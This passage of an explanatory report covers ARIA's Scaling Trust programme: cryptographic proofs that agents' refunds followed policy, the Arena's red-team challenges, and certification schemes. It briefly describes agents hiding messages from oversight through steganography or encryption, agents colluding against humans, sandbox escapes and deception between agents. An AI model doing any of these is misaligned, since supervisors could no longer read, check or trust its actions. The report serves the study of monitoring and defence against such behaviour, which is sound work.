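| The shop's owner | The refund was no larger than the price paid | Nothing, but the owner needs a short answer |
| The customer | The shop refunded the full price of order 7731 | Other orders, the agents' instructions, the shop's spending limits |
| The payments vendor | The coordinator had authority to request this amount | What the customer bought and complained about |
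| An outside auditor | Every refund that month followed the shop's rule | Names, products, prices and messages |

The auditor's case is the hardest, because the auditor has to check thousands of refunds but doesn't need to see any customer's data. A zero-knowledge proof could help, because it lets someone prove a claim about hidden data without revealing the data. The thesis gives the example of a patient who lets a researcher verify something about a health record without handing over the record.

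For a refund, such a proof might work as follows.

1. The order database signs its answer to the lookup, and the bank signs a receipt for the refund. The shop's system puts both records into a Merkle tree, described earlier, and sends the root *R* to the auditor.
2. The shop's software computes a proof of this claim, in which *p* is the price paid and *a* is the amount refunded:

`The log with root R contains a signed lookup for order 7731 with price p, and a signed receipt for order 7731 with amount a, and a ≤ p.`

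3. The auditor checks the proof using *R* and the public keys of the database and the bank. The auditor doesn't learn *p* or *a*.

If the agents had refunded £48, the claim would be true and the proof would pass. The £480 refund is more than £48, so the claim is false and the shop has no practical way to produce a valid proof. The auditor could ignore refunds with valid proofs and ask for the full traces of the rest. A missing proof wouldn't show what went wrong, since the proving software might have crashed.

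The privacy a proof gives also depends on what its reader already knows. The bank knows that it paid out £48, so it could infer from a valid proof that the kettle cost at least £48. If the shop's rule were that a refund must equal the price, the bank could infer the exact price from the same proof.

### A valid proof of a bad refund

A valid proof can show that agents followed a rule even when the rule is inadequate. Suppose the shop's policy had required only that the payments agent pay whatever the coordinator requests. The agents followed that rule, so the £480 refund would have come with a valid proof of compliance. The most important decision would have come in the first component, when the shop's owner and the agent wrote the policy. An auditor should therefore read the rule before accepting proofs that the agents obeyed it.

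The proof also covers only the refunds in the log. As with other signed records, the auditor needs the bank's own count of refunds to find any that the log omits.

The computation these proofs require limits what a report can prove. ARIA regards programmable cryptography, the family of methods that includes them, as not yet practical for many applications. It can work today when the calculation is light, such as comparing two signed numbers, or when users can tolerate a long wait. Proving that a certain language model produced "£480" from the order record would take much more computation, because the proof would have to cover the model's whole calculation. Secure hardware, which can confirm what program it ran, is already practical for similar jobs but gives weaker guarantees. Either method would show that the model made the mistake, but not why. ARIA's research track includes work on short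 proofs that agents carried out or delegated a task correctly.

The only specific tool that the call lists under Report is what ARIA calls a Security Auditor. It takes a protocol's specification and the software that implements it, and produces an audit report on whether the software is correct. It could confirm that the shop's refund software contains the price check, but it wouldn't read the trace, so it couldn't show that the agents used that software for order 7731.

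### What ARIA told applicants

One applicant asked whether ARIA would give priority to orchestration frameworks or would also consider tools for interpreting agents' traces. ARIA answered that orchestration would be a priority and that interpretability falls under reporting and "will also definitely be important". It told another applicant that it would fund extensions to existing interpretability tools to support monitoring at scale and make them work with orchestration and evaluation frameworks.

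A team could therefore ask ARIA to fund software that connects a trace platform such as Langfuse to an evaluation framework such as Inspect. The team would have to release the new software under both the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, but could keep the rights to anything it already owned. ARIA is less interested in paying teams to open-source systems they have already built.

ARIA has not defined a schema for the traces that Report will read, and it expects to need several approaches. That gives researchers freedom, but two funded teams could build reporting tools that can't read each other's traces. An applicant could reduce this risk by starting from OpenTelemetry's conventions and adding the fields the proof needs, such as signatures and the policy version.

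ARIA also told applicants that "this is not an AI safety programme" and that proposals focused too heavily on safety would be at a disadvantage. It referred those applicants to Safeguarded AI, another ARIA programme. A proposal for a monitoring tool therefore has a better chance if it explains how the tool helps agents' users trust a deal, rather than how it helps catch a misbehaving model.

Some of the programme's goals could make monitoring harder. ARIA wants tools that work "without needing sophistication or regular human intervention". People would then read a report about a payment afterwards instead of approving it first, so the protocol itself would have to block a payment such as a £480 refund. The thesis also lists steganography, hiding a message inside something innocent, among the abilities that could give agents an advantage over people and ordinary software. Its definition includes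 concealing the true nature of an interaction "from oversight". ARIA acknowledges that agents with cryptographic skills might collude against humans, and that autonomous systems nobody can interpret pose significant risks. If two agents encrypt or disguise their messages, a supervisor learns little from reading them, and a trustworthy report becomes more important.

The programme is still taking applications. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* funding page lists "verifiable reporting" among the components ARIA wants, and ARIA expects to fund only a few projects through this rolling call. Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*, gives the latest deadline as 31 October 2026. ARIA also funded some short exploratory projects between December 2025 and February 2026. One of them, at the University of Cambridge, reviewed ways to make supply-chain data cryptographically verifiable, according to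 ARIA's *Scaling Trust* page on these projects.

### Benchmarks and live challenges in the Arena

The Arena will test agents with benchmarks and challenges. A benchmark measures one skill without a live opponent, and anyone can download and run it on their own computer. A challenge is a live session between several agents, each with a task to complete and a security policy to follow.

ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) describes a kind of challenge in which agents earn points for finding the items their private lists share, but lose points if any of them learns more than that. For example, two shops might want to know which customers have made false refund claims at both. If they exchange their lists, each learns all the other's names. Exchanging hashes of the names could still reveal too much, because one shop could hash the names of all its own customers and look for matches. A cryptographic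 protocol called private set intersection would reveal only the names on both lists. ARIA wants to see whether agents can work out without a hint that they need such a protocol.

This kind of challenge also shows why a transcript may not be enough to judge an agent. Much of a successful session would be encrypted, so a reader couldn't easily tell whether a name had leaked. The scorer would have to check the protocol or test what each agent knew afterwards.

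ARIA plans to give each agent separate scores for utility (whether it completes its tasks) and security (whether it respects its policies). A security score alone would reward an agent that leaks nothing because it never communicates, even though such an agent is useless. Keeping the scores separate makes some agents hard to rank. If one completes 90 of 100 tasks and leaks data in eight, while another completes 70 and leaks nothing, their ranking depends on how heavily leaks are penalised. ARIA expects to refine the scoring with its partners and the contestants. It also plans to measure cost and how well an agent performs across different challenges.

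Some teams will enter as red teams, whose only goal is to make other agents break their policies. ARIA will enter its own basic red team and basic agent for comparison. In its call for proposals, ARIA announced an initial prize pool of £8 million, with £250,000 a quarter divided among the active challenges and a £1 million grand prize each season. Winners must open-source their agents to collect the money.

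ARIA also uses these scores to judge the tools it funds. It will look at a component's effect on an agent's utility and security, its cost, how fast it helps agents negotiate, and how many organisations adopt it. A reporting tool that explains a session after it ends might not change any of the Arena scores. It would do better in a challenge that rewards proof, such as one ARIA is considering in which agents must produce an unforgeable receipt showing that a robot performed a physical action.

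In its March request for proposals, ARIA planned to launch the Arena in October 2026 and set aside about £10 million to build and run it over three years. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust* page, the Arena will now open in early 2027 as a physical site in the UK. Agents will run organisations in a small economy, trading, making payments, operating machines and selling real products. ARIA is building the Arena with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design. Andon Labs already runs Vending-Bench Arena, which tests how agents bargain and collude in a shared market.

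### What the Arena will record

The March request required an engine that runs the challenges and records transcripts. ARIA wanted all results, including transcripts, to be open to anyone "at some point". The thesis proposes making work open by default after 60 days, with longer delays for newly discovered security flaws.

The transcripts may leave out much of what happens inside a team. ARIA did not intend to host the contestants' agents or require a particular framework or communication protocol, and contestants may keep their strategies secret during a season. If the refund team ran its agents on its own computers, the engine could record the £480 payment but not the records agent's message giving the coordinator the wrong price. The team would have to share its trace before anyone else could find the cause.

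Even so, public transcripts would be useful to people who build monitoring tools. The failure-attribution benchmarks described earlier mostly contain teams of agents that were trying to cooperate. In the Arena, some agents will try to deceive others, and the organisers will know which teams were assigned to do so, so a developer could test whether a scanner finds the deception. Real payments would also leave records that the agents didn't write.

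With £1 million at stake, contestants might try to alter the records. ARIA asked its partner to plan for sandbox escapes by agents, fake leaderboard entries, theft of other teams' strategies, and attempts to overload the system. These examples don't include tampering with transcripts, but the list isn't meant to be complete. ARIA also plans an independent safety committee to advise on matters such as rule changes and the disclosure of security flaws.

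### Microsoft, NVIDIA and AIUC-1

Companies are working on some of the same problems without waiting for the Arena. Microsoft's open trust stack, which includes ASSERT and ACS, uses one trace format for both evaluations and run-time checks. With a shared format, the shop could test its price rule on practice refunds and then apply it to live ones without the conversion losses described earlier. NVIDIA followed with an agent safety platform in September 2026. Because both companies are suppliers, a customer or auditor who wants an independent opinion still has to find someone else to examine the traces.

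AIUC-1, a certification scheme for AI agents, provides such an examiner. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also works on insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. Under the scheme, companies are expected to log what their agents do and produce, so that people can investigate incidents and explain the agents' behaviour. An outside auditor reviews the company's safeguards, and testers try to make the agent fail.

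A certificate is much easier for a customer to use than a trace, but it describes the system in general, so the shop could hold a valid one and still refund £480 for a £48 kettle. In a dispute over order 7731, the customer or the bank would need evidence about that particular run, which ARIA wants the Report component to supply.
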